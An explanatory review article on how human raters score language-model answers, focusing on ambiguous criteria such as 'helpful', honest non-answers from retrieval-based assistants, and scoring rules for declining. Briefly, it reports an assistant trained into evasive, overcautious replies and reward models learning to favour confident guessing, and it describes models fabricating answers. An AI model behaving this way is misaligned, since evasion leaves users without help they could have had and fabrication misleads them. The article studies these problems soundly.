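# Human rating of language model answers: how misread criteria such as helpfulness distort scores

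## How people rate the answers of language models

In human rating, raters (many papers call them evaluators or annotators) read a question and a language model's answer, then score the answer on one or more qualities, such as accuracy, clarity or helpfulness. Researchers and companies average these scores and use the results to compare models, train them and test cheaper automatic scoring methods. The averages are less reliable when raters misunderstand the quality they are scoring, and raters do not always interpret a word like "helpful" as the people who designed the rating task intended.

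Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant whether she can carry unused parental leave over into the next year. The assistant searches the staff handbook, which has a page on parental leave but no rule about carrying it over, and replies that it found nothing on this. Two raters score the reply for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. One gives it 5 because the employee now knows that the handbook doesn't answer her question and that she should ask the personnel office. The other gives it 1 because she asked a question and got no answer. Both raters read the reply carefully, but they disagree about what "helpful" means. Their average score of 3 rates the reply as middling, although neither rater thought it was.

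### Why an assistant replies that it found no answer

Assistants of this kind commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training, which normally doesn't include a private staff handbook. With RAG, the company loads the documents the system should answer from into a knowledge base, and software splits them into passages. For each question, a search program finds the passages that match best and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of such an assistant, in which 55 users in roles such as operations, legal and support asked it roughly 4,000 questions.

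If the passages contain nothing useful, the model may still fabricate a fluent answer. An employee who plans her year around an invented leave rule is worse off than one who knows she has to ask. Builders therefore often restrict the model to the search results. The default prompt in AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting* does this, and also requires the model to say that it could not find an exact answer when the results contain none. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* advises builders to switch off the General Knowledge setting if the agent should answer only from the information they supplied. Microsoft warns that with the setting on, the agent also answers questions unrelated to its domain.

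The assistant in the handbook case did what its builders wanted. It gave an honest non-answer, a truthful statement that the knowledge base does not contain the answer. The employee had asked an unanswerable question, meaning one whose answer is not in the knowledge base, though someone in the personnel office may know it. Real cases are similar. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) describes a product assistant that replied that the manual section it had did not mention turning on a television by voice and described only the power button. FactScore, an automatic measure that splits a reply into separate facts and checks each one, gave this reply 0.5. The researchers thought the reply appropriate and dropped the measure for the test set in which most replies were of this kind.

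Cohere, a company that builds models for businesses, tests its systems on questions about workplace policies and technical documents, including some questions that the documents cannot answer. In *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name, automated judges scored the model at 96% accuracy on answerable questions and 91% on unanswerable ones. An earlier Cohere model, Command R+ Refresh, scored 95% on the unanswerable questions but only 78% on the answerable ones, as one would expect from a model that declines too readily. A good assistant has to answer the first kind of question and decline the second, and a single helpfulness score can hide which of these it failed to do.

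The search step can fail as well. In *CLAPNQ* (2024), a set of questions over Wikipedia passages, the best search models placed the right passage among their first ten results for 88% of the answerable test questions. For the other 12%, the knowledge base holds the answer, but a model given only those ten results doesn't receive the passage it needs. If the model then replies that the knowledge base has no answer, the reply is false. Whether raters can notice this error depends on what they are shown.

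### What raters see and what they record

Raters see at least the question and the answer. In the evaluation of *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and testing RAG systems, two raters also saw the retrieved passages and judged whether those passages supported each statement, regardless of what they themselves knew to be true. *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (Abeysinghe and Circi, 2024) studied EdTalk, a chatbot that answers questions about long education reports, and let raters consult the reports. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters compare two conversations with an assistant. They must click buttons to see the policy the assistant had to follow and any knowledge base it had, and they are told that most pairs do not require either. A rater who scores the handbook reply without opening the handbook cannot tell whether the assistant gave no answer because the handbook contains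 none or because it failed to look for one.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts, and found no dominant format for the judgements. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some papers use several formats.

| Format | What the rater does | Share of papers |
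|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | Decides whether the answer passes, for example whether the source supports it | 26% |
| Choice between two answers | Picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed | 22% |
| Likert scale | Picks a step on an ordered scale, often 1 to 5 | 22% |
| Numeric scale | Gives a number within a range | 21% |
| Categories | Attaches a label, such as a type of error | 13% |
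| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | 3% |

Each format has a drawback. A yes/no check has no middle option for a slightly flawed answer, so small errors affect the result more than they would on a scale, as Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*. Scales allow for degrees, but the same reviewers warn that raters disagree more when a scale has more steps. Choosing between two answers is easier, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that raters often agree more when they choose than when they score. However, the choice records only which answer the rater preferred. It does not show whether both answers were poor, or why a rater preferred a fabricated answer to an honest non-answer.

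Some teams ask raters both to score answers and to compare them. According to *Command A*, Cohere's raters see one prompt and two answers in random order. They score each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), can tick common faults, and then say whether one answer is much better than the other, slightly better or tied.

When raters choose words instead of numbers, designers often convert the words to numbers afterwards. In *ragR*, "supported" becomes 1 and "unsupported" becomes 0. *MEMERAG* (2025), a test set of RAG answers in several languages, has a third label for sentences whose support is challenging to determine, and anyone who wants an average has to decide what number to assign to that label. Designers can also weight right and wrong answers unequally. Croxford and colleagues cite a medical test set on which a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses a quarter of a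 point. The score then depends partly on how bad the designers consider a wrong answer to be.

### Rubric, criterion and anchor

A rubric is the written set of criteria, scales and instructions that raters work from. A criterion is one quality that they score separately, and an anchor is a description of what earns a given score on the scale. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), four trained raters scored 60 machine-written interpretations of interview excerpts on accuracy, nuance and coherence, using a full rubric with a definition, a list of expectations and anchors for each criterion.

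Splitting quality into criteria requires raters to ignore most of what they notice, which is unnatural. *PADMÉ* explicitly instructs raters that a conversation can fail its task and still be the better one on the criterion in question. A rater who follows that rule will sometimes vote for an answer they think is worse overall.

Many rubrics give less detail. Abeysinghe and Circi explained each of their five criteria (relevance, informativeness, correctness, clarity and hallucination) in a line or so. They gave their human raters sample answers worth 1, 3 and 5, and the raters had to work out 2 and 4. For an automated judge, the same researchers wrote out all five anchors for correctness, from an answer that is wrong compared with the facts (1) through one that is partly correct (3) to one that is correct (5). "I dont know", the reply EdTalk is prompted to give when the facts support no answer,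 is hard to place on that scale, so anyone who applies these anchors has to make up a rule for it.

The wording of an anchor can also unintentionally keep an honest non-answer from getting the top score. In *ragR*, an answer earns the top rating for answer relevance if it directly addresses the question and provides the requested information. An honest non-answer can directly address the question, but by definition it does not provide the requested information, so a literal reading of the anchor rules out the top rating however truthful the answer is.

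Readers of published scores often cannot check what raters took a criterion such as "helpfulness" to mean. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, 98% named the qualities rated, but only about half reported the guidelines given to raters.

### From single ratings to a published figure

Human rating is expensive, and published scores often rest on few raters and few samples. Mei and colleagues found a median of three raters and 170 rated samples among the papers that gave these details, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found three to five raters in most studies of RAG systems. Raters can score the same answer very differently. In the EdTalk study, on questions that asked the chatbot to recall something from the reports, an expert's median score for correctness was 2 and a novice's was 5. The study had only one rater of each kind, so we can't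 tell how much of the gap came from knowledge of the reports and how much from different ideas of correctness.

Evaluators then have to combine several ratings into one. Only about 30% of the papers in the review by Mei and colleagues described how disagreements were resolved. The most common method was majority vote, followed by averaging or discussion until the raters agreed. The method can change the score. If a third rater joined the two in the handbook case and also gave the reply a 5, its score would be 5 by majority vote but 3.7 by averaging.

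The same scores can also give different results depending on how they are summarized. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports 1-to-5 scores both as a mean and as a success rate, the share of answers that score 4 or more. An automated judge gave those scores, but the same calculations apply to human ratings. If one system's four answers score 5, 5, 5 and 1 and another's all score 4, both systems have a mean of 4, but their success rates are 75% and 100%.

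For choices between two answers the usual figure is the win rate. Cohere calculates it in *Command A* by counting a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A tie counts as half a win, so a model that wins 380 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 360 has a win rate of (380 + 30) / 800, or about 51%. Cohere uses around 800 prompts and an average of 65 raters for a full comparison. Command A had a win rate of 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o on Cohere's 350 general prompts, which is less than two prompts above an even split.

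To compare more than two language models, analysts often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each language model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that A beats B is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), so two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. The strengths rank all the models in a single list, even if some pairs were never compared directly.

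### What the ratings are for

The most visible use of ratings is to compare systems, where the choice of test questions matters as much as the scale. In *CLAPNQ*, three raters scored each answer from 1 to 4 on whether it looked appropriate and whether it was faithful to the passage, but they gave these scores only for answerable questions. The averages therefore don't show how raters treat an honest non-answer to an unanswerable question.

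Companies also use ratings to choose among candidate versions of a model before release. They run automated tests first because these are quick. Cohere then sends the most promising candidates to human raters because, according to *Command A*, perceived quality remains difficult to measure automatically. A team can use these ratings alongside its test results to decide whether a new version is ready.

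Ratings also shape language models through reward models, which learn to predict human preference. Developers commonly collect pairs of answers with the raters' choices and train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *mR3* (2025) also covers other designs, with reward models that take a rubric as part of the input and score a single answer, pick the better of two, or return true or false. If raters regularly prefer a confident guess to an honest non-answer, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to learn that preference, and training will then reward the language model for guessing.

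Researchers also use human ratings to check automated judges, which are language models that score answers in place of people. Automated judges are cheaper than human raters: *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* cites rough figures from earlier studies of $10 to $50 per thousand items for an automated judge and $1,000 or more for human evaluation. To check a judge, researchers have people rate the same answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for instance, compares two automated judges with nine human raters on 300 answers to 100 questions. At EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers in which people and automated judges rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Because the human scores are the standard in such comparisons, a judge that scores honest non-answers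 as the designers wanted will look unreliable if the human raters marked them down by mistake.

### From intended quality to average

Each of these uses involves the same steps. Designers write a criterion to describe the quality they want rated. Raters interpret the criterion and score answers accordingly, and the scores are then averaged. The designers' understanding of the criterion is its intended reading, and a rater's understanding is the perceived reading. A rater has misread the criterion when the two differ in a way that changes the score, though the wording may be at fault.

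How a rater interprets the criteria is the hardest part of the process to observe, because only the score is recorded. Croxford and colleagues note that the less specific the instructions are, the more a rater's own beliefs about the task shape the result. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that raters often conflated criteria that the rubric separated, including correctness, relevance and groundedness.

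In the handbook case, it is unclear which rater misread the criterion, and the published average is 3 either way. The rating of 1 is the misreading if the designers wanted to reward an assistant for being honest about the handbook's limits, while the 5 is the misreading if they wanted to know how often employees get their questions settled.

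## What designers mean by "helpful" and what raters take it to mean

Whether a rater has misread "helpful" depends on what the designers meant by it, and designers differ. Some let raters decide what the word means, some split it into several checks, and some rank it below truthfulness. The same answer can therefore count as helpful in one study but not in another.

### How designers have defined the word

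Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant when it collected training data for an early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chat with a model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. The researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize, and they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

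The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. But they did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without a written definition to consult, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement came from different ideas of helpfulness and how much from careless choices or nearly equal replies. Even the researchers did not always consider the more helpful reply the better one. In a separate test set, they chose some replies that admit ignorance as better, although they described them as honest but unhelpful.

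Sun, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, wanted to know whether assistants give more helpful answers about rich countries than about poor ones, so they needed a definition that raters could apply. They counted a reply as helpful only if it passed three yes/no checks:

- It is relevant and coherent, which means that it stays on topic and follows logically from the conversation.
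- It is useful, which means that it addresses the issue in the question and moves the task forward or finishes it.
- It is informative, which means that it gives specific information or details.

Three crowdworkers applied the researchers' three checks to each of 254 replies from conversations between people. The researchers then asked the workers whether the checks covered their own idea of helpfulness, and promised a bonus for naming anything missing. For about 94% of the replies, the workers added nothing. This partly supports the definition, although the workers answered just after applying the checks, which may have limited what else came to mind.

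None of the checks covers truth, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify facts. In one of their examples, two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, give different frequencies for the same radio transmitter in Luxembourg, so at least one is wrong. The researchers' automatic classifier, trained on the workers' labels, still marks this example as helpful. It marks another example, in which ChatGPT answers that it has no information about a monument, as unhelpful.

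Truth comes first in the instructions for RAG-QA Arena, a test that compares answers from RAG systems with answers written by people. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-QA Arena*, define helpful information as information that is relevant to answering the question, and truthful information as information that correctly answers it. They add that truthful information is helpful by definition, which makes truthfulness the stricter requirement. A complete answer includes as much truthful and helpful information as possible. Raters see a question and two answers, and apply these rules in order:

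1. If one answer is entirely truthful and the other contains something untruthful, prefer the truthful one.
2. If both contain something untruthful, prefer the one with less of it.
3. If both are entirely truthful, prefer the one with more truthful or helpful information.
4. If the answers look equally good or are too hard to tell apart, choose "not sure".

Under these rules, a short, correct answer beats a detailed one that contains a single error. Under the checks used by Sun and colleagues, the detailed answer could pass while the short one fails for being too generic. However, Han and colleagues tell raters to treat information as untruthful if they find it difficult to judge, and do not show them the retrieved passages. An answer can therefore lose the comparison because of a correct but unfamiliar claim.

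Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, reviewed earlier evaluation frameworks, found more than 20 criteria and reduced them to eight. Their nearest equivalent to helpfulness is usefulness, which they define as how useful a response is in answering the question, for example by guiding next steps, suggesting actions or indicating urgency. This definition is circular, so its meaning depends mostly on the examples, which emphasise action. An answer that explains ear infections well but does not tell a parent when to see a doctor would lose marks. Correctness, clarity and depth are separate criteria here, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had to weigh all of them in a single choice.

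### One answer under four readings

A rater who is told only to score how "helpful" an answer is has to decide what the word means. Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant whether the company will pay for her train ticket to a conference in June. Under the handbook's only sentence on train travel, the company pays if a manager has approved the trip. The assistant replies: "Yes, as long as your manager has approved the trip. Enjoy the conference!" Four raters who each interpret "helpful" differently might score this reply as follows.

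| Reading of "helpful" | Score (1 to 5) | The rater's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user got what she asked for | 3 | She still has to find out whether her manager approved the trip |
| The reply was the best possible with the material available | 5 | It correctly gives the only rule in the handbook |
| The reply was thorough | 2 | It does not explain how to claim the money or which tickets qualify |
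| The reply was pleasant | 4 | It is short, clear and friendly |

The scores are invented, but each reading has some basis in what designers write or raters do. Getting the user what she asked for is close to what Sun and colleagues call useful. Builders who restrict an assistant to a knowledge base have reason to want the best reply that the knowledge base allows. Thoroughness resembles the informativeness check and the completeness that Han and colleagues ask for. Pleasantness rarely appears in definitions of helpfulness, but it matters to readers. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 118 of 443 positive comments praised an appropriate tone.

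Raters who read "helpful" differently would also reward different changes to the assistant. The rater who wants thoroughness would score the reply higher if it included instructions for claiming the money. The handbook contains none, so the assistant would have to make them up. A rater who scores how well the reply uses the handbook would then give it a lower score, if she checked the instructions against the handbook.

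The four raters would agree on many other answers. If the handbook covered train travel in full and the assistant summarized it correctly and politely, all four could give the answer a 5. Their scores would differ mainly on partial answers, curt answers and answers limited by the documents. High agreement on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that raters interpret "helpful" the same way.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and rater error

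When raters disagree, the designers need to know whether the raters made mistakes or the instructions allowed more than one score. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It calls a task ambiguous if it provides too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if it does not clearly show where to draw the line.

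In their example of ambiguity, raters are asked whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The question does not indicate which meaning applies, so neither rater has been careless.

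"Helpful" is ambiguous in the same way if the rubric doesn't specify which of the four readings is meant, and it can still be vague when the rubric does. Suppose the designers define a helpful answer as a thorough one. Two raters may accept this definition and still score the train reply differently, because only one of them expects claim instructions in a 4. Designers can remove ambiguity with a definition, but to reduce vagueness they need anchors that show where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Even then, some borderline cases remain. In one worked example for RAG-QA Arena, Han and colleagues accept both "not sure" and "slightly better" as correct ratings of the same pair.

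Guerdan and colleagues formalize the idea with a valid response set, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. For the Cheesehead question, the set is {yes, no}. For the train reply, it would be {2, 3, 4, 5} if the only criterion raters had was the word "helpful". A score of 1 is hard to defend under any of the four readings, so it would point to rater error, such as a slip or a reversed scale.

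Evaluators usually ignore such sets. They combine the human ratings into one "gold" label per item and measure how often a model's response matches it:

usual score = P(model's response = gold label)

Guerdan and colleagues argue that a response should count as correct if it matches anything in the valid response set:

true score = P(model's response is in the valid response set)

Suppose an automated judge labels 100 answers, 20 of which have two valid labels. If the judge always gives a valid label but matches the gold label on only half of those 20, its usual score is 90% and its true score is 100%. In an experiment with randomly generated data, the usual score was too low, and the error grew with the share of items that had more than one correct response. Because the data were synthetic, the experiment shows the direction of the error under its assumptions but not its size in real evaluations.

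The framework covers only tasks in which raters choose from fixed responses, so it fits a five-point scale but not a written comment. It also requires someone to decide which interpretations are reasonable. The 4 for a pleasant tone is valid if the designers consider tone part of helpfulness, and an error if they don't.

### The same reply with more or less context

How raters interpret a criterion also depends on what the designers show them. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested this in *Context Does Matter* by showing raters the same replies with different amounts of the earlier conversation. They used 40 dialogues in which one person recommends films to another. People wrote both sides, so the study tests how raters behave rather than how well a language model answers. The raters were 78 crowdworkers in the United States, with three rating each reply on each criterion.

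For relevance, the raters decided whether the recommended film matched the user's request. For usefulness, they chose between very, somewhat and not useful, and they also saw the user's next message. Siro and colleagues added this message because a film can match the request and still not be useful, for instance if the user dislikes its main actor.

The table shows agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

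| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some of the earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All the earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| A message with the user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation. Those who saw no earlier messages often could not tell what kind of film the user wanted, and they rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues think that raters assume a reply is relevant when they have no evidence against it.

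Showing raters the full conversation lowered their agreement on usefulness. Sometimes the system recommended a film that the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user replied that they would watch it. A rater who goes by the user's reaction will call the recommendation useful, while a rater who notices the repetition may call it a wasted turn. The extra context gave raters a second sensible basis for judgement, and the instructions did not tell them which to use.

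The labels also changed when raters saw the earlier messages. The relevance label stayed the same for 61% of replies, but the usefulness label stayed the same for fewer than 15%. If raters had picked at random among the three options, about a third of the labels would have matched, which suggests that the added context shifted the usefulness labels in a consistent direction rather than just making them noisier. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only about 40 replies. Still, two teams could ask raters the same question about the same replies and publish different usefulness scores because one team showed more of the conversation.

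Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users themselves, so they could not determine which labels were right. Showing raters the original request produced the highest agreement on both criteria and saved them from reading the whole conversation. But the researchers caution that the usefulness labels these raters agreed on may not always have been the most accurate.

### Whether a score measures the quality in its name

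Raters can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is named after. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of guidelines that tell raters to label a comment as derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. The task is neither ambiguous nor vague, so careful raters will agree almost perfectly, but their labels will mislead if the list is bad. A rubric that defined an answer as helpful whenever it contained at least three pieces of advice would have the same flaw, because raters would agree on high scores for padded answers.

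Agreement in real studies has the same limit. In the study by Sun and colleagues, raters of the human conversations reached kappas between 0.61 and 0.79 on the three checks. The raters could apply the checks consistently, but a reply that passed might still have been false or helped no one.

Researchers can look for evidence of validity by asking raters for their reasons and comparing these with the scores. Huang and colleagues did this in an online survey of 191 people in the United States who care for children. They prepared 40 questions about common childhood infections, which medical experts checked, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one in a brief, formal, evidence-based or empathetic style. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions. The caregivers rated their satisfaction with each answer overall and with eight of its qualities, all from 1 to 5, and commented on what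 they liked and disliked. This produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

The comments show that caregivers used "detail" in a sense the criteria did not capture. Huang and colleagues defined thoroughness as the level of detail and depth in a response, and comprehensiveness as the breadth of aspects covered. Of 415 negative comments, 116 complained about a lack of detail, which looks like a request for longer answers. Yet 120 complained that answers were too long or did not get to the point. When the researchers read the complaints about detail more closely, they found that caregivers often missed something specific:

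- what to do next, including which symptoms to watch for and when to see a doctor
- where the information came from
- why the chatbot recommended a particular step

A developer who saw only a low score for thoroughness might make the model's answers longer, which would add to the most frequent complaint and might not supply what was missing.

In the survey, answers rated as more thorough also tended to receive higher overall ratings. Huang and colleagues modeled how each rating related to overall satisfaction while holding the other seven constant. One extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53, and one for thoroughness multiplied them by 2.15. For comprehensiveness the figure was 1.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Caregivers may have associated broad coverage with excess length, or the overlap with thoroughness may have hidden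 its effect. These associations do not prove cause, because each caregiver gave all the ratings together and may have raised several of them out of a general liking for the answer.

Caregivers rated how satisfied they were with an answer's empathy, not how much empathy it contained. They called answers cold in 77 negative comments and too empathetic in another 37, and some found the sympathy fake or patronizing. Empathy had the lowest average of the eight qualities, 3.77 out of 5, but because either complaint can lower the score, a developer can't tell from the average whether to make the answers warmer or cooler.

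In this survey, the researchers defined even "accuracy" as the perceived correctness of the response, which is about as much as a caregiver without medical training can judge. A high score shows that an answer seemed right to its readers. Anyone who later quotes it as evidence that the medical advice was correct is misreading the criterion, though the raters made no mistake.

### When the criterion is the problem

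A rater is clearly wrong if the instructions settle the case and the rater doesn't follow them. In RAG-QA Arena, a rater breaks the first rule if they notice a false statement in one answer but still prefer it to a fully truthful one because it has more detail. The same choice is harder to fault when the designers don't rank the criteria. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers could reasonably disagree about whether a short or a long reply was more helpful.

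The workers' preference for replies with dead links falls between these cases. The researchers had told them not to reward lies, and the definition was clear enough on this point, but a worker who never clicked on a link didn't know that it was dead. The checking failed, and the researchers had not expected the workers to check in any depth.

Sometimes raters follow the criterion correctly and the designers dislike the result. Besides collecting helpfulness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke its models and pick the more harmful of two replies. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, reports that the workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant learned to evade, and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation. The researchers thought this made it less transparent and less helpful, so they set out to train an assistant that is never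 evasive. The workers had made no obvious mistake, since they were asked to judge harm and an evasive reply does little harm. The criterion didn't cover transparency or helpfulness, which the designers also cared about.

The complaints about detail in the caregiver survey also suggest that a criterion is missing, because many people gave similar reasons for their dissatisfaction that neither thoroughness nor comprehensiveness covered. Huang and colleagues propose adding a criterion for how efficiently an answer gives caregivers the information they need to make a decision. If the designers instead trained raters to apply the old definition of thoroughness more strictly, they would probably get more consistent scores but overlook what the caregivers were missing.

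Whether designers should adopt the reading most raters share depends on what they want to measure. The caregivers' own reading is the right standard for predicting whether caregivers will be satisfied, but a poor one for deciding whether the advice is safe. Huang and colleagues left out criteria that require medical expertise, such as how harmful an answer might be, because caregivers could not judge them. They also warn that some sources caregivers trust, such as the health website WebMD, are not always accurate. A warning that a doctor would insist on can also annoy caregivers.

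Whether a low score for the train reply is a misreading depends on the purpose of the rating, as with the parental-leave reply. If the company wants to know whether employees get what they need, a 2 is fair because the reply lacks claim instructions, and the company can fix this by adding them to the handbook.

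## Rating a model that says the knowledge base has no answer

Raters who score a reply such as "The handbook has no rule on this" have to decide what "helpful" means. They also have to determine whether the handbook lacks the rule, which the reply alone doesn't show.

### Four possible outcomes

The knowledge base either contains the answer or doesn't, and the system either answers or declines, which gives four cases. The table shows how raters should score each case on three common criteria. Groundedness is the extent to which the sources support a reply's claims.

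| Is the answer in the knowledge base? | What the system does | Accuracy | Groundedness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers | High if the answer matches the documents | High if the documents support each statement | High if the answer is correct and settles the question |
| Yes | Declines, saying there is no answer | Low, because the statement is false | Low, because the documents contradict it | Low, because the user misses an answer that was available |
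| No | Answers | Unclear until someone checks elsewhere | Low, because the documents do not support the answer | Low if the answer is false; if it is true, the user gets help but has no source for it |
| No | Declines, saying there is no answer | High, because the statement is true | High, because a check of the documents confirms it | High as the best possible reply, low as a measure of whether the user got what she asked for |

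The reply in the parental-leave case deserves high scores for accuracy and groundedness, and raters could reasonably disagree only about its helpfulness. If the handbook did have a rule about carrying leave over, the same reply would deserve low scores on all three criteria.

Small differences in wording can change these scores. If the search program misses the right page, "the handbook has no rule on this" is false, but "I found no rule on this" is still true. Groundedness is also hard to rate because no single passage can show that something is missing. A rater who looks for one may label an honest non-answer as unsupported.

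A system that answers without support may still be right, because the language model learned many facts in training. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) measured how often a model answers without support. They wrote questions from Singapore government material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they removed the fact that answers it and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model declined about 2% of the time with a simple prompt and no documents, and about 61% of the time when it was given retrieved passages and told to rely on nothing else.

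When the model did answer, an automated judge rated 23% to 33% of its answers at least partly correct, depending on the prompt and search method, and the rest mostly incorrect.

### What human raters are known to do

There is little direct evidence on how people score honest non-answers. A direct test would compare raters' helpfulness scores for honest non-answers and fabricated answers to the same unanswerable questions. The closest studies leave out part of this test.

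Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, had three people rate 100 replies from an assistant for the Danish National Encyclopedia on a scale from 1 to 5. Answer relevance averaged 4.18 across all the replies, so the average doesn't show how the raters scored replies that declined to answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, asked three people to label 70 replies to unanswerable questions. The labels recorded whether a reply declined, not how helpful it was.

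Anthropic's researchers called some admissions of ignorance honest but unhelpful, and the classifier built by Sun and colleagues marked one as unhelpful. These findings make it plausible that raters penalise honest non-answers, but they don't show how large or how common the penalty is. The claim that raters routinely mark down such answers rests on examples like these and on rubrics such as the one in *ragR*, where an honest non-answer cannot meet the description of the top relevance score.

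### Scoring rules for declining

Anyone who scores non-answers has to decide how they compare with correct and wrong answers. Test designers have done this in several ways, and their choice determines whether a system can raise its score by guessing.

An early approach, used in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), was to label answers as truthful and as informative separately. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it avoided stating anything false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" counted as truthful. Because a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful, they also labeled whether an answer was informative, meaning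 that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

The researchers rated the answers themselves. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so 37% were truthful but uninformative. A person who answered a sample of the questions with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

These models are long outdated, but the results still show why one score isn't enough. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected how often its answers were truthful, but not how often they were both truthful and informative, so most of the gain in truthfulness must have come from uninformative answers. With only the truthfulness label, the researchers could have mistaken that gain for an increase in correct, informative answers.

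SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 50, it is correct on 40% of all questions and on 80% of those it attempted. The first figure measures how often the user gets a correct answer, and the second measures how far she can trust the answers she gets.

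LiveRAG, a 2025 competition for RAG systems, instead assigns points for correctness: −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for declining, 1 for a correct answer that includes irrelevant material, and 2 for a correct answer that doesn't. The questions were machine-written from documents in a shared collection, so each had an answer there and a perfect system would never need to decline.

Published results do not always separate non-answers from wrong answers. *RAGtifier* (Cofala, Xion and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came third. For the team's own tests, it reports the shares of answers that an automated judge scored 1 or 2, but omits the rest. For one method, Astute RAG, the two shares add up to 94.1% on questions that need a single document. Readers cannot tell how many of the remaining 5.9% were wrong answers and how many were non-answers.

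#### How large should the penalty be?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match:

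penalty = t / (1 − t)

A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is the chance of earning the point minus the expected penalty:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0 only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so a model scores highest on average by answering above the threshold and declining below it. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the same model would average 0.2, so it should answer.

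The same calculation gives thresholds for other scoring rules. On the LiveRAG scale, answering raises the model's expected score if its confidence is above one-third for an answer that would earn 2 points, or above one-half for one that would earn 1. The medical test set deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, so its threshold is only 20%, assuming that giving no answer scores 0.

The penalty can decide which of two assistants looks better. In the invented example below, both assistants can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The cautious one declines the other 40, while the bold one guesses at them and gets 10 right.

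| Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| ¼ point | 60 | 62.5 |
| 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points | 60 | −20 |

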